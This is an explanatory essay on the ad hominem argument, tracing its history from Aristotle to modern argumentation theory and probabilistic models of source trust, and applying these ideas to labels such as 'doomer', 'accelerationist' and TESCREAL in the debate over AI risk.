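# Ad hominem: when attacking the arguer is a fallacy and when it is relevant

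## What ad hominem has meant and the forms it takes

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by pointing to something about the person who makes it, such as a character flaw, a financial interest, a gap between what they say and what they do, or the company they keep. The Latin phrase means "to the person". Most people now use it to name a mistake in reasoning, though Christopher Tindale (2012), in *Ad Hominem Arguments*, calls personal attacks fallacious only when they go wrong in particular ways. For most of its history, the phrase had a different meaning that had little to do with insults.

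An example in Richard Whately's textbook *Elements of Logic* (first published in 1826) shows how much the phrase "ad hominem" can cover. A sportsman who is called barbarous for killing hares and trout for amusement replies, "why do you feed on the flesh of animals?" Whately thought this a fair answer to most of the people likely to make the charge. They usually say that they kill from necessity, which Whately calls a plain falsehood, since a large part of mankind lives in good health without meat. When that defence fails, they say that animals would overrun the earth if nobody ate them, which does not excuse eating fish. Whately says the true reason is that they enjoy the taste and do not like to admit it.

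When the sportsman answers the charge of cruelty by saying that his critics eat meat, he could be doing any of three things. He may be arguing that, since they accept having animals killed for their own pleasure, they must either allow him the same or explain the difference. A vegetarian critic would have nothing to answer. The sportsman may instead be attacking his critics as hypocrites whom nobody should listen to. Or he may think he has shown that field sports are not cruel, which is a mistake, because hunting and eating meat may both be wrong. Whately held that the reply establishes only that "this man is bound to admit it", and that it becomes a fallacy when the sportsman presents it as a proof for everybody.

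### How the meaning changed

Arguing from an opponent's own commitments is much older than Whately. David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces it to a discussion in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* of the principle that nothing can both be so and not be so. Aristotle separates absolute proof from proof "relative to this person". The principle allows only the second kind. Nobody can derive it from anything more certain, but an arguer can show a particular opponent that something he has already granted commits him to it. Thomas Aquinas, commenting on Aristotle in the thirteenth century, called such a proof a *demonstratio ad hominem*. Galileo used "ad hominem" for an argument from premises that the opponent accepts and the arguer does not, to a conclusion that the opponent cannot accept. Maurice Finocchiaro, whose study of the subject appears in *Arguments about Arguments*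 (2005), thinks that John Locke's ideas on the matter may go back to Galileo.

The use of the term for personal attack also goes back to Aristotle, but less directly. Aristotle distinguished solutions that work against every bad argument of a given kind from solutions that depend on what a particular opponent grants. Boethius translated the latter as *solutio ad hominem*, and by the twelfth century, Hitchcock reports, logicians were using those words for a sham solution that attacks the questioner without answering the argument. Writers of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries also applied the term to counter-charges, digressions, and pleas that the offence was trivial. They looked down on these devices as no part of logic, but did not call them fallacies.

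Locke used *ad hominem* in its respectable sense. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he lists four kinds of argument that people use to win agreement or at least silence opponents. An argument *ad verecundiam* cites eminent men, so that dissent looks immodest. An argument *ad ignorantiam* challenges the opponent to accept the proof offered or produce a better one. To argue *ad hominem* is "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", and Locke adds that the name was already known. He thinks only the fourth kind, *ad judicium*, which draws its proofs from the foundations of knowledge or probability, truly instructs.

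Locke had a good reason for ranking ad hominem below ad judicium. If you show me that I am in the wrong, it does not follow that you are in the right. You have shown that my principles conflict and that I must give one of them up. This may leave me readier to hear the truth, but the truth itself has to come from proofs and from "light arising from the nature of things themselves". Locke thought ad hominem limited, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry points out, he never called it a fallacy.

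Arthur Schopenhauer sharply distinguished this kind of argument from mere insult. He wrote his notes on debating tricks between about 1826 and 1831, and most of them were published only after his death. In English, they open *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer; the Art of Controversy* (2004). He says a thesis can be refuted *ad rem*, by showing that it does not fit the facts, or *ad hominem*, by showing that it does not fit what the opponent has said or admitted. Quoting Kant can refute a follower of Kant, for example, but the proof holds only for people who share that allegiance. Schopenhauer also counted a person's conduct among his admissions, which stretched the idea and allowed some unfair attacks, such as his sixteenth stratagem of asking a man who defends suicide why he does not hang himself.

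Schopenhauer's thirty-eighth and last stratagem is for a debater who is losing. He turns from the subject, "as from a lost game, to the disputant himself", and becomes rude. Schopenhauer named this *argumentum ad personam* to distinguish it from ad hominem, though he saw that one can lead to the other in real quarrels. He placed the retort "Yes, and you also said just now" half-way between them, since it turns from the point in dispute to the opponent's earlier statements. He advised the victim to reply calmly that the remark has no bearing on the matter and go on with the argument, but doubted that many people could. English usage never adopted his distinction, and "ad hominem" came to include personal attacks.

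Whately's book shows the change under way. He reports that other logicians loosely describe ad hominem as an argument addressed to a man's "peculiar circumstances, character, avowed opinions, or past conduct". People can easily mistake an argument addressed to someone's character for an argument about it. As far as Hitchcock can find, Whately was also the first writer in more than twenty-three centuries to apply the word "fallacy" to ad hominem. He applied it only to the misuse, in which someone presents a proof that one opponent must accept as a proof that everyone must accept.

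Augustus De Morgan went further in his *Formal Logic* of 1847, where he wrote that ad hominem arguments generally answer the wrong point. His examples were recrimination, the charge of inconsistency and the parallel case, and he denied that the sportsman's case was a true parallel. De Morgan's "generally" allowed exceptions, which W. S. Jevons ruled out. In Jevons's *Elementary Lessons in Logic*, in the 1882 edition that Hitchcock cites, the ad hominem argument rests on "the character or position of those engaged in it" and is by its nature irrelevant. Jevons's examples are very different from what Locke meant by the term: a barrister whose instructions read "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney", an accused man who says his prosecutor is just as bad, and a speaker in Parliament who objects that the proposer of a law is not the man to bring it forward.

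Jeremy Bentham had already described the same tactics under other names. In his *Handbook of Political Fallacies* (1824), he criticized politicians who try to turn attention "from the measure to the man" by accusing an opponent of bad character, bad motives, inconsistency or suspicious connections. His list is very close to the modern one. Later logicians applied the Latin name, which had meant something different, to these tactics.

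By the middle of the twentieth century, textbooks routinely classed ad hominem as a fallacy. The 1961 edition of Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* briefly describes eighteen informal fallacies and lists abusive and circumstantial ad hominem among the fallacies of relevance. Textbook writers like Copi told students that to fault an argument they must say what is wrong with it, and that facts about the arguer are irrelevant. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin attacked this way of teaching, which he named the "standard treatment", as "debased, worn-out and dogmatic", without logic or historical sense.

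The charge of having no historical sense is easy to support in the case of ad hominem. Students learned a blanket rule under a name that came from Locke, who had not condemned what the rule forbids. The rule also left out De Morgan's qualifier "generally", and as far as Hitchcock's history shows, nobody had argued for dropping it. The blanket rule may still be true, but it needs a defence that the tradition never supplied, and after 1970 the question of when a fact about a speaker bears on a claim was open again. Hitchcock concludes that there is no such fallacy.

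### The forms in use today

From here on, "ad hominem" has its modern sense, and carries no verdict on whether the argument is a good one.

An **abusive ad hominem** attacks the speaker's character or competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is rejecting Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police arrested her last year for hunting without a license. Her plan may be excellent even if she broke the law. Much real abuse does not argue for any conclusion. In 1970 Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, told the House of Commons that a government plane would have to refuel in mid-Atlantic on its way to Biafra. George Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, said that it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered that it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. Hitchcock says that this joke about drink proves nothing and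 does not seem meant to. Schopenhauer would have called it ad personam, and it let Trudeau avoid admitting that Hees was right.

A **circumstantial ad hominem** is a charge that interest or bias explains the speaker's position. In March 2006 an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper questioning whether Brigitte Bardot, who was campaigning against the seal hunt, was really compassionate. Another reader replied sarcastically that no one would ever suspect him of defending the hunt for the fur trade's profits. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton uses "circumstantial" for a charge that someone's conduct or commitments are inconsistent, and Copi's textbook also puts such charges under that heading. Below, the word refers only to charges of interest or bias.

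**Tu quoque** ("you too") is the charge that a speaker's conduct contradicts what they say. For example, we might ignore a neighbour's advice to exercise regularly because she takes no exercise herself. This is a mistake, because her habits are not evidence of what exercise would do for us. The sportsman's retort also accuses his critics of inconsistency, but how we classify it depends on what he concludes. He is arguing as Locke described if he concludes that his critics owe him an explanation. Concluding that hunting is harmless would be the same mistake as ignoring the neighbour's advice.

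**Poisoning the well** means discrediting a speaker in advance, so that the audience discounts what they say. The phrase is associated with John Henry Newman, the Anglican priest who became a Catholic. In 1864 the novelist and clergyman Charles Kingsley, who had accused Newman of teaching that priests need not be truthful, announced in a pamphlet that he would doubt every word Newman might write. Newman complained that this was poisoning the wells. Unlike an ordinary insult, it left him no possible defence, because anything he said in reply would count as more cunning.

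**Guilt by association** discredits a claim or a person by linking them to a disliked group or idea. Schopenhauer lists it as his thirty-second stratagem. Critics used it against Locke in the 1690s, in pamphlets that Mark Longaker examines in *The Unethical Ad Hominem*. John Edwards, a Calvinist clergyman, called Locke a Socinian, a member of a sect that denied the Trinity. Locke said that he had never read the Socinian writers, and Edwards answered that Locke had not denied talking to some of them. Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, was more polite and more dangerous. He tied Locke's theory of knowledge to Hobbes and Spinoza, and pointed out that John Toland, whose book had been burned by Parliament in England and Ireland, began from assertions very like Locke's.

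These were disputes about heresy. Longaker finds that neither Locke nor Jonas Proast used association in their long controversy over religious toleration, though one might expect it there and Locke could easily have placed Proast among the persecutors of dissenters. Locke did not object to all personal argument. He poisoned the well himself when he wrote that Edwards's business was to impose belief by authority or, failing that, by "falsehood and bawling". When opponents accused him of inconsistency, he patiently disputed the evidence. He refused to answer only association on its own terms, because he held that a lover of truth cares what a book contains and not who wrote it. Longaker takes this to be more an ethical objection, in defence of tolerant debate, than a logical one.

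### Bulverism

Locke had a personal reason to want guilt by association ruled out of argument, because English law let the authorities fine, imprison or exile convicted heretics. Longaker grants that fear of being linked to heretics probably played a part in Locke's principle, but that motive has no bearing on whether Locke was right.

C. S. Lewis coined the term **Bulverism** for the mistake of thinking that explaining why someone holds a belief refutes it. In an essay of the 1940s, he imagined five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hearing his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute anybody, and that he can succeed by assuming his opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly. Lewis thought Bulverism was everywhere in his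 own century, with Freudians tracing every belief to a complex and Marxists tracing it to class. He argued that you must show that a person is wrong before you start explaining why.

The order matters because a person can have a motive for a belief whether or not it is true, as a father can for stating a theorem. Lewis's other example is a man who has done his accounts and says that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums, because studying the man's psychology will reveal nothing about the balance. If the sums are wrong, wishful thinking may then explain the mistake.

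The rule has a limit. Suppose there are no accounts, and the man only says he feels sure the money is there. His feeling is then the only evidence, so where it came from matters a great deal. If he would have felt just as sure if the money were missing, his confidence gives a listener no reason to believe him, though the money may still be there.

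## How to judge whether an attack is relevant and how much weight it deserves

The man who only feels sure that he has money in the bank gives his listener nothing to examine except himself. Most speakers offer some evidence and some personal assurance, and an attack on them may damage the assurance while leaving the evidence as it was. Four checks help to separate the two:

1. Is the allegation supported?
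2. Does the case rest on the speaker's word?
3. Is the conclusion "false" or only "trust this source less"?
4. How much less?

A listener can ignore an attack if there is no good evidence for the allegation. Even a true allegation does not weaken an argument that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. An attacker who concludes from the allegation that the speaker's claim is false has gone too far, but the listener can still accept that the speaker deserves less trust, and then has to decide how much less.

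### Walton's questions

The first three checks come from Douglas Walton, who sorts everyday arguments into schemes. Each scheme is a pattern of premises and conclusion with a list of critical questions for testing it. The conclusions are provisional. For example, we can infer that Tweety flies from the fact that Tweety is a bird, but we must withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

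In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) describes a direct attack as having one premise, that the speaker has a bad character, and the conclusion that we should not accept the speaker's argument. To judge such an attack, he asks how good the evidence for the charge is, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the attacker wants us to reject the claim outright or only to give less weight to the speaker's support for it. Walton thinks such attacks are often reasonable. For example, a lawyer who shows that a witness has often lied helps the court, which has to rely on the witness's honesty.

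A charge of inconsistency adds a step, because the attacker first takes the conflict between the speaker's words and deeds as a reason to doubt the speaker's sincerity, and then concludes that the speaker's argument has lost some or all of its plausibility. Here Walton also asks whether the conflict is real and whether the speaker can explain it.

His example is a mother who tells her child not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy. The child answers, "You smoke yourself. So much for your argument against smoking!" The allegation is true, since the child has seen her smoke. She may have a good explanation, such as that she has tried hard to stop but nicotine is addictive, which is another reason for the child never to start. Her habits do not affect any medical evidence she gives about what smoking does to the lungs, but if the child has only her assurance, the child can reasonably wonder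 whether she believes what she says. In either case, the child cannot conclude that smoking is safe.

Conflicts between word and deed are often less clear than this one. In 2005 the New York chef Rocco DiSpirito backed a boycott of Canadian seafood that the Humane Society of the United States was promoting to stop the seal hunt. The sealers called him a hypocrite because his restaurant served foie gras, which comes from force-fed geese. A senior Humane Society official replied that the group opposed foie gras too, but that this issue was about seals. The charge may have weakened DiSpirito's standing as a friend of animals, but it did not support the sealers' case, because both practices can be cruel and nobody was relying on a chef's word about how sealers kill seals.

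Sometimes a speaker's word is nearly the only evidence for a claim. In *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, Woods (2007) imagines Sarah arguing that Lou can't have had dinner with a certain woman last night, because he had an appointment in Cambridge and dislikes her. Harry says he saw them together. His word settles the matter if Sarah trusts him, but gives her little reason to change her mind if she knows he is a liar.

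Bias needs slightly different handling from lying. Woods says the worry with a liar is whether we can trust him, while with a biased person it is often whether he can trust himself. He may give too much weight to evidence for his side and fail to take in evidence against it, without noticing. So even when he lays out his evidence, his case can rest partly on his word, because his listeners are relying on him to have looked for evidence against it. The sensible response is to look for what he left out.

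### Hitchcock's objection

Hitchcock accepts that a speaker's faults do not make a claim false, but he denies that people often argue as if they did. He follows the philosopher Trudy Govier in defining a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is common in real arguments and characteristically deceptive. By this definition, a rare mistake is not a fallacy, and neither is a form of argument that is sometimes sound.

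One of Hitchcock's examples comes from a 2005 public talk on climate change. Howard Barker, a cloud physicist with the Meteorological Service of Canada, claimed on a slide that people with much to lose from a change of policy were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. A textbook would treat this as an argument that the critics were wrong. When a questioner asked what the audience should conclude, Barker answered that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. He later agreed with Hitchcock by email that he had meant to warn people to examine the critics' arguments very carefully.

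Hitchcock's clearest example of reasoning from a person's defects to the quality of his thought comes from Adam Smith, who told students of rhetoric that the third Earl of Shaftesbury had been too sickly for abstract reasoning. Hitchcock finds this highly speculative, citing Stephen Hawking. He faults the supposed link between a weak body and weak thinking. If there were such a link, Smith's argument would be reasonable.

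Walton and Hitchcock would give the smoker's child much the same advice, but they disagree about the word "fallacy" and about how to read real attacks. Walton applies the word to the bad uses of a form that also has good ones. Woods sides with Hitchcock on this because he thinks the mistake is too blatant to tempt many people. As for real attacks, Walton, unlike Hitchcock, took Trudeau's joke about Hees as an argument against taking Hees seriously.

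Hitchcock is probably right that few people would put the bad inference into words. But he has only a handful of examples, he reads them generously, and Barker explained himself only when asked. Audiences can also draw conclusions that a speaker never states. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. If so, an attack can sway people even if nobody makes the inference that Hitchcock was looking for. Anyone unsure what an attack is supposed to prove can ask the attacker, as Barker's questioner did.

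### Attacks that shut people out

In pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed in Amsterdam, an argumentative move is a fallacy if it hinders two people from settling a disagreement on the merits. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) lists ten rules for such discussions. Under the first, the **freedom rule**, neither side may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or questioning one. A personal attack breaks this rule when it makes the opponent seem not worth answering.

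Many personal attacks are legitimate. A politician may argue that another politician is unreliable. It is also proper to attack people who support a claim by posing as experts. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who smokes. If a patient says that smoking must be harmful because his doctor told him so, a friend may point out that the doctor smokes, since the patient has appealed to her authority. But if the doctor herself says that smoking is harmful and the patient immediately objects that she smokes, he has ended the discussion before she could give a reason.

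Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested whether ordinary people share these rules. In the study of personal attacks in their 2009 book, 92 Dutch secondary-school students who had never been taught about fallacies read 48 short dialogues. They rated the second speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Twelve dialogues contained abusive attacks, twelve circumstantial attacks and twelve tu quoque attacks. In the other twelve, the reply was just as blunt but broke no rule. In one of these, a man asks to borrow a car, saying he is a great driver, and the second speaker replies that he damaged it both times he borrowed it before.

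| Mean rating | At home | In politics | In science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 3.29 | 2.89 | 2.57 | 2.91 |
| Circumstantial | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.90 |
| Tu quoque | 4.92 | 4.77 | 3.66 | 4.45 |
| No rule broken | | | | 5.29 |

Abuse is the rudest of the three, but the researchers doubted that the students were simply marking down rudeness. One reason was that the students were harsher about attacks in science than in politics, although both settings were formal. The researchers also asked 24 other students to explain their ratings. They could not classify more than a third of the answers. Of the rest, 64 were complaints that the reply was irrelevant, 62 described a breach of the rules and only 19 mentioned politeness.

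The students were instructed to assume that both speakers were telling the truth. Their ratings therefore show how people judge an attack when they take the allegation to be true, but not when they doubt it. The ratings also don't show whether the attack should change anyone's mind. Interrupting a speaker to bring up his record of lying can be unfair even when that record is useful to know about.

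An attacker can also exploit the exception for false experts. Van Eemeren and Garssen report two later experiments in which people found abusive attacks less unreasonable when the attacks looked like replies to someone posing as an authority. Before accepting an attack on someone's expertise, it is worth confirming that the person had relied on that expertise.

### How much less to trust a source

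The fourth check needs some probability theory. Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. Write *C* for a claim and *a* for a speaker's assertion of it. P(C) is how likely the listener thought the claim beforehand, which is called the prior. The theorem gives the belief that the listener should have after hearing the speaker:

P(C | a) = P(a | C) P(C) / [P(a | C) P(C) + P(a | not C) P(not C)]

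What matters is how much more likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true than if it were false. Oaksford and Hahn split that likelihood into two parts, according to whether the speaker is reliable (*R*) or not:

P(a | C) = P(a | C, R) P(R) + P(a | C, not R) P(not R)

The same equation holds with "not C" in place of "C". In the simplest version, a reliable speaker asserts the claim whenever it is true and never when it is false. An unreliable speaker asserts it half the time, whether it is true or false.

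Suppose that a woman urges you to invest in her company, and you know nothing about it, so you start out 50% sure that it is a good investment. If you are 99% sure that she is reliable, the chance that she would recommend a good investment is 99.5% and the chance that she would recommend a bad one is 0.5%. Her recommendation therefore makes you 99.5% sure that the investment is good. Then someone tells you that she is a sociopath, and you become only 50% sure that she is reliable. The chances that she would recommend a good investment and a bad one become 75% and 25%, so you are now only 75% sure that the investment is good.

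Now suppose your doctor, who turns out to be a smoker, tells you to give up smoking. You already had good reason to think quitting would help you, so your prior is .8. The same loss of trust makes much less difference here.

| Prior | Belief if P(R) = .99 | Belief if P(R) = .5 | Belief if P(R) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 (the investment) | .995 | .75 | .5 |
| .8 (giving up smoking) | .999 | .92 | .8 |

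The figures are only illustrations, and cutting the doctor's reliability to .5 is generous to her critic, because her habit is weak evidence about her medical knowledge. They still show that an attack on a source deserves the most weight when listeners know the least about the subject.

The last column shows the limit of what discrediting a source can do. If the speaker's word is no evidence either way, belief in the claim should return to the prior. It should fall below the prior only if the speaker is more likely to assert the claim when it is false than when it is true. Suppose a car dealer recommends 80% of his bad cars, to get rid of them, and only 20% of his good ones. A buyer who thought a car equally likely to be good or bad should put the chance that it is good at 20% after hearing the dealer recommend it. If the dealer instead praised every car equally, his praise would give the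 buyer no reason to change his estimate. So if an attacker shows only that a speaker has a motive to make a claim whether or not it is true, we have reason to disregard the speaker's word but no reason to believe the opposite.

Partial trust in a source also limits how far its evidence can raise belief. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) calculate that if the prior is .5 and the chance that the source is reliable is .6, no evidence the source reports, however strong it sounds, can raise belief above .8. In one of their experiments, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales judged arguments such as a claim that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from a wowee.com address. Students found the arguments more convincing when the source was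 good and when the evidence was strong, and ratings were especially high when both were true, as the model predicts.

Oaksford and Hahn tested the model on personal attacks with 32 psychology students in London. In a typical dialogue, one person has heard a man argue that Fords drive better, and another replies that the man doesn't know the first thing about cars. In separate parts of the study, the students judged how strongly the first person had believed the claim before the attack and how strongly that person should believe it afterward. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean belief fell from .50 to .37. The type of attack had no main effect. Attacks that broke the freedom rule worked about as well as a control in which someone answered a scientist's claim to be honest by saying that she had twice been caught tampering with results. Oaksford and Hahn reasoned that those attacks should have been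 less convincing if people treated breaches of the rule as bad arguments.

This is weak evidence against the Amsterdam theory. The sample was small, and each type of attack appeared with only one topic. Some secondary tests suggested that abuse changed belief less than the other types did, but no difference between any two types remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the eight averages, but Oaksford and Hahn had adjusted four priors by hand to fit them. The two groups also asked different questions. Van Eemeren and his colleagues asked whether a reply was reasonable, and they had said that reasonable arguments and convincing ones are not always the same.

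Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, repeated the 2009 study in a version that measured changes in belief. They found that people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant as evidence, and concluded that the pragma-dialectical theory could not explain the results. They also think it very unlikely that jurors can disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. If they are right, barring any mention of the witness's bad character works better than telling jurors to forget it.

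### When the evidence can be checked directly

All these calculations concern a listener who has only the speaker's report. In his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a listener who can also examine the reasons. We trust a geologist about rocks because geologists tend to believe what there are good arguments for. Once we have the arguments and can judge them, a geologist's agreement adds little. In the language of probability, the argument **screens off** the speaker's authority, and it screens off a bad reputation in the same way.

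Suppose a convicted fraudster announces a proof of a theorem. If he keeps the proof to himself, his record is a good reason to doubt him. But if he publishes it in a form that Lean can check, his record stops mattering, because Lean is a program that verifies whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers should still make sure that the formal statement means what he says it means and that he hasn't slipped in an extra assumption, but they can do both without trusting him.

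Few arguments can be checked completely by the reader. When a company cites data that nobody else may see, readers have only its word for them, so its honesty matters. Selective evidence is harder to spot. A drug company might run twenty trials and publish only the three that went well, and a reader could check all three without finding an error. The company's interest in the result is then a reason to ask about the other seventeen. Yudkowsky makes a related point that experts are more likely than other people to know of any evidence against a view, so hearing their arguments does not entirely replace their authority.

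People often have no time to check a claim. Oaksford and Hahn observe that ordinary investors are usually outsiders who lack the knowledge to assess a deal. They suggest that fewer people might have lost money to Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, if more had recognised what sort of man he was. Someone able to audit his accounts would not have needed to judge his character.

In his essay *How to Disagree* (2008), the programmer and investor Paul Graham ranked replies from worst to best: name-calling, ad hominem, complaints about tone, bare contradiction, counterargument, refutation, and refutation of the central point. In his example of ad hominem, a senator writes an article in favour of higher pay for senators, and someone replies that of course a senator would think so. Graham allows that this may be relevant, but calls it a very weak form of disagreement. Such a reply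 is usually weak against a published argument, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves. The ranking is a poor guide to testimony. If a witness says that he saw the accused at the scene, there may be no reasoning to refute, and the best reply may be that the witness was in another town that night.

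## How to judge labels and comparisons with religion in the AI-risk debate

Schopenhauer's thirty-second stratagem is a quick way to dismiss an assertion by putting it into "some odious category", such as Arianism, Spinozism, atheism or mysticism. He says the trick works even if the connection is loose or only apparent. Anyone who uses it assumes that the assertion really belongs to the category, and that somebody has already refuted the whole category, so that it "does not contain a word of truth".

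Sometimes both assumptions are correct. An engineer who calls a design a perpetual-motion machine has given a good reason to stop studying it, because physics rules out every machine of that kind. The labels in the debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe are rarely so clear-cut. Most cover several claims at once, and a set of ten claims is false as a whole if even one of them is false. A critic can therefore refute the set without refuting the claim under discussion.

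### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil used "doomer" for those who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. Some willingly called themselves doomers, and one, a US Army Ranger, advised the others to "adopt a positive attitude". In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". A year later, Jonathan Franzen wrote a *New Yorker* essay doubting that anyone could still avert climate catastrophe, and the argument over it brought the word to a wider public.

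People who worried about AI already had their own term, "P(doom)", for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The term, which dates from about 2009, became well known in 2023, and supporters of faster AI development began calling their opponents "doomers".

The stereotypical doomer has given up, so the word is a poor fit for many of the people it now describes. At an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres suggests Eliezer Yudkowsky as perhaps the best example of an AI doomer. Whatever the faults of his programme, Yudkowsky has not given up, since he wants an indefinite pause in AI research and an international treaty to enforce it.

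The word also covers very different opinions. Some people take a doomer to be anyone who thinks extinction is worth worrying about, while others reserve the word for those who put its probability above 80%. An opponent would need different evidence against each view:

| View | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Extinction is plausible enough to act on | Showing that the risk is negligible, or that acting on it would do more harm than good |
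| Extinction is more likely than not | Showing that the probability is below one half |
| Extinction is nearly certain unless development stops | Showing that people have a realistic chance of surviving continued development |

Good evidence that safety methods partly work might refute the last of these views without refuting the first. So "that's just doomerism" satisfies neither of Schopenhauer's assumptions until the speaker says which view they mean and what refuted it.

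In September 2026, allies of President Trump were trying to make Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), which put the word in quotation marks. Nine days earlier, the headline of *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) had described Trump's "war on AI doomers" with no quotation marks around "doomers". In a CNN headline preserved in Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, a Trump official answered talk of human extinction with "OK, 'doomer'". Amodei runs a company that builds the kind of system Yudkowsky wants to stop, so a listener learns very little about what either man believes from a label that fits both.

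Critics of the word "doomer" object mainly that it turns an estimate into an identity. Someone who puts the risk at 30% can lower it to 10% after reading something persuasive, but people find this much harder once they are labelled doomers, because it then means changing sides. Critics also say that few people called doomers chose the name, and that many who use it mean it as an insult.

The usual reply is that a movement with a large political programme needs a name, and that no other short one has caught on. "AI safety" now covers people who work on quite different problems. Yudkowsky's substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never became widely used. "AI pessimist" would include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who criticizes talk of extinction as harshly as she criticizes the AI companies. Some people who work on AI risk also use "doomer" among themselves without meaning harm.

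That is a fair defence of the word as a name, since a headline writer may not have room for anything longer. But anyone judging a claim can describe the position itself, such as "she puts the risk at 20% and wants the government to license large models", and then start checking whether she is right.

### "Accelerationist" and "decel"

The term "accelerationist" has roots in the 1970s, when the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari speculated that forces set loose by capitalism might be turned against it. A group at the University of Warwick took up the idea, and one of its members, Nick Land, came to see capitalism as an autonomous force that dissolves existing social orders as it speeds up. The name "accelerationism" came from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who borrowed it from the science-fiction writer Roger Zelazny. In the 2010s the name also became attached to white supremacists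 who hope to bring society down through violence.

The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, chose the name as a play on "effective altruism". The earliest known reference to it is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. One of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Supporters believe that unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, will solve problems like poverty and war. They generally think that the risk of extinction is negligible and that competition between many AI systems would handle it better than regulators would. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

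Calling Verdon an accelerationist is therefore accurate, but it doesn't refute his views. His critics still have to show that the risk is serious or that markets would handle it badly. The label also doesn't connect him with the violent far right, who want the collapse of the civilisation he wants to expand. He does have a connection to Land, who has expressed support for e/acc, but that doesn't make either man wrong.

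The label "accelerationist" is less accurate for people who never adopted it. Torres divides the movement around advanced AI into doomers and accelerationists, mainly by how likely they think AI is to kill everybody. By that measure, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely is an accelerationist. But that person may also want strict rules on the use of AI in hiring and policing, in which case they would be right to reject the label. A business owner who complains about red tape but has no opinion about superhuman machines would also be right to reject it.

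Supporters of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists", and use the same term for the degrowth movement, which wants less economic activity. The insult thus groups people who would delay one technology with people who object to growth in general. It fits Yudkowsky badly, because Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes him, along with Andreessen, as assuming that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars.

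People can also use a label as an excuse not to listen. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay by internetofbugs, says nobody should ever debate AI doomers, accelerationists, evangelists or company employees, because they use vague terms and change the meaning when challenged. This advice breaks the freedom rule, whichever group it is applied to. The complaint about vagueness has some basis, though. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes artificial superintelligence both as better than every human at almost every mental task and as smarter than humanity collectively. These descriptions differ, and a reader can ask which one a given argument relies on.

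### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres made up the word TESCREAL from the initials of seven ideologies:

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, which looks forward to settling space and creating posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
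| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humanity should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason and decide better; here, the community that Yudkowsky founded |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

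Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* tries to explain why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the argument begins with Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. By the 1990s, a second wave hoped to do this within a single generation, through genetic engineering and other technology.

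Transhumanism links the two waves. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed it, and Torres says they reasoned that if we can perfect humanity, we might as well go beyond it. The other six ideologies, in this account, grew out of transhumanism or became closely tied to it. They share members, hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices among them, such as a preoccupation with IQ and approving citations of Charles Murray, whose work they regard as racist.

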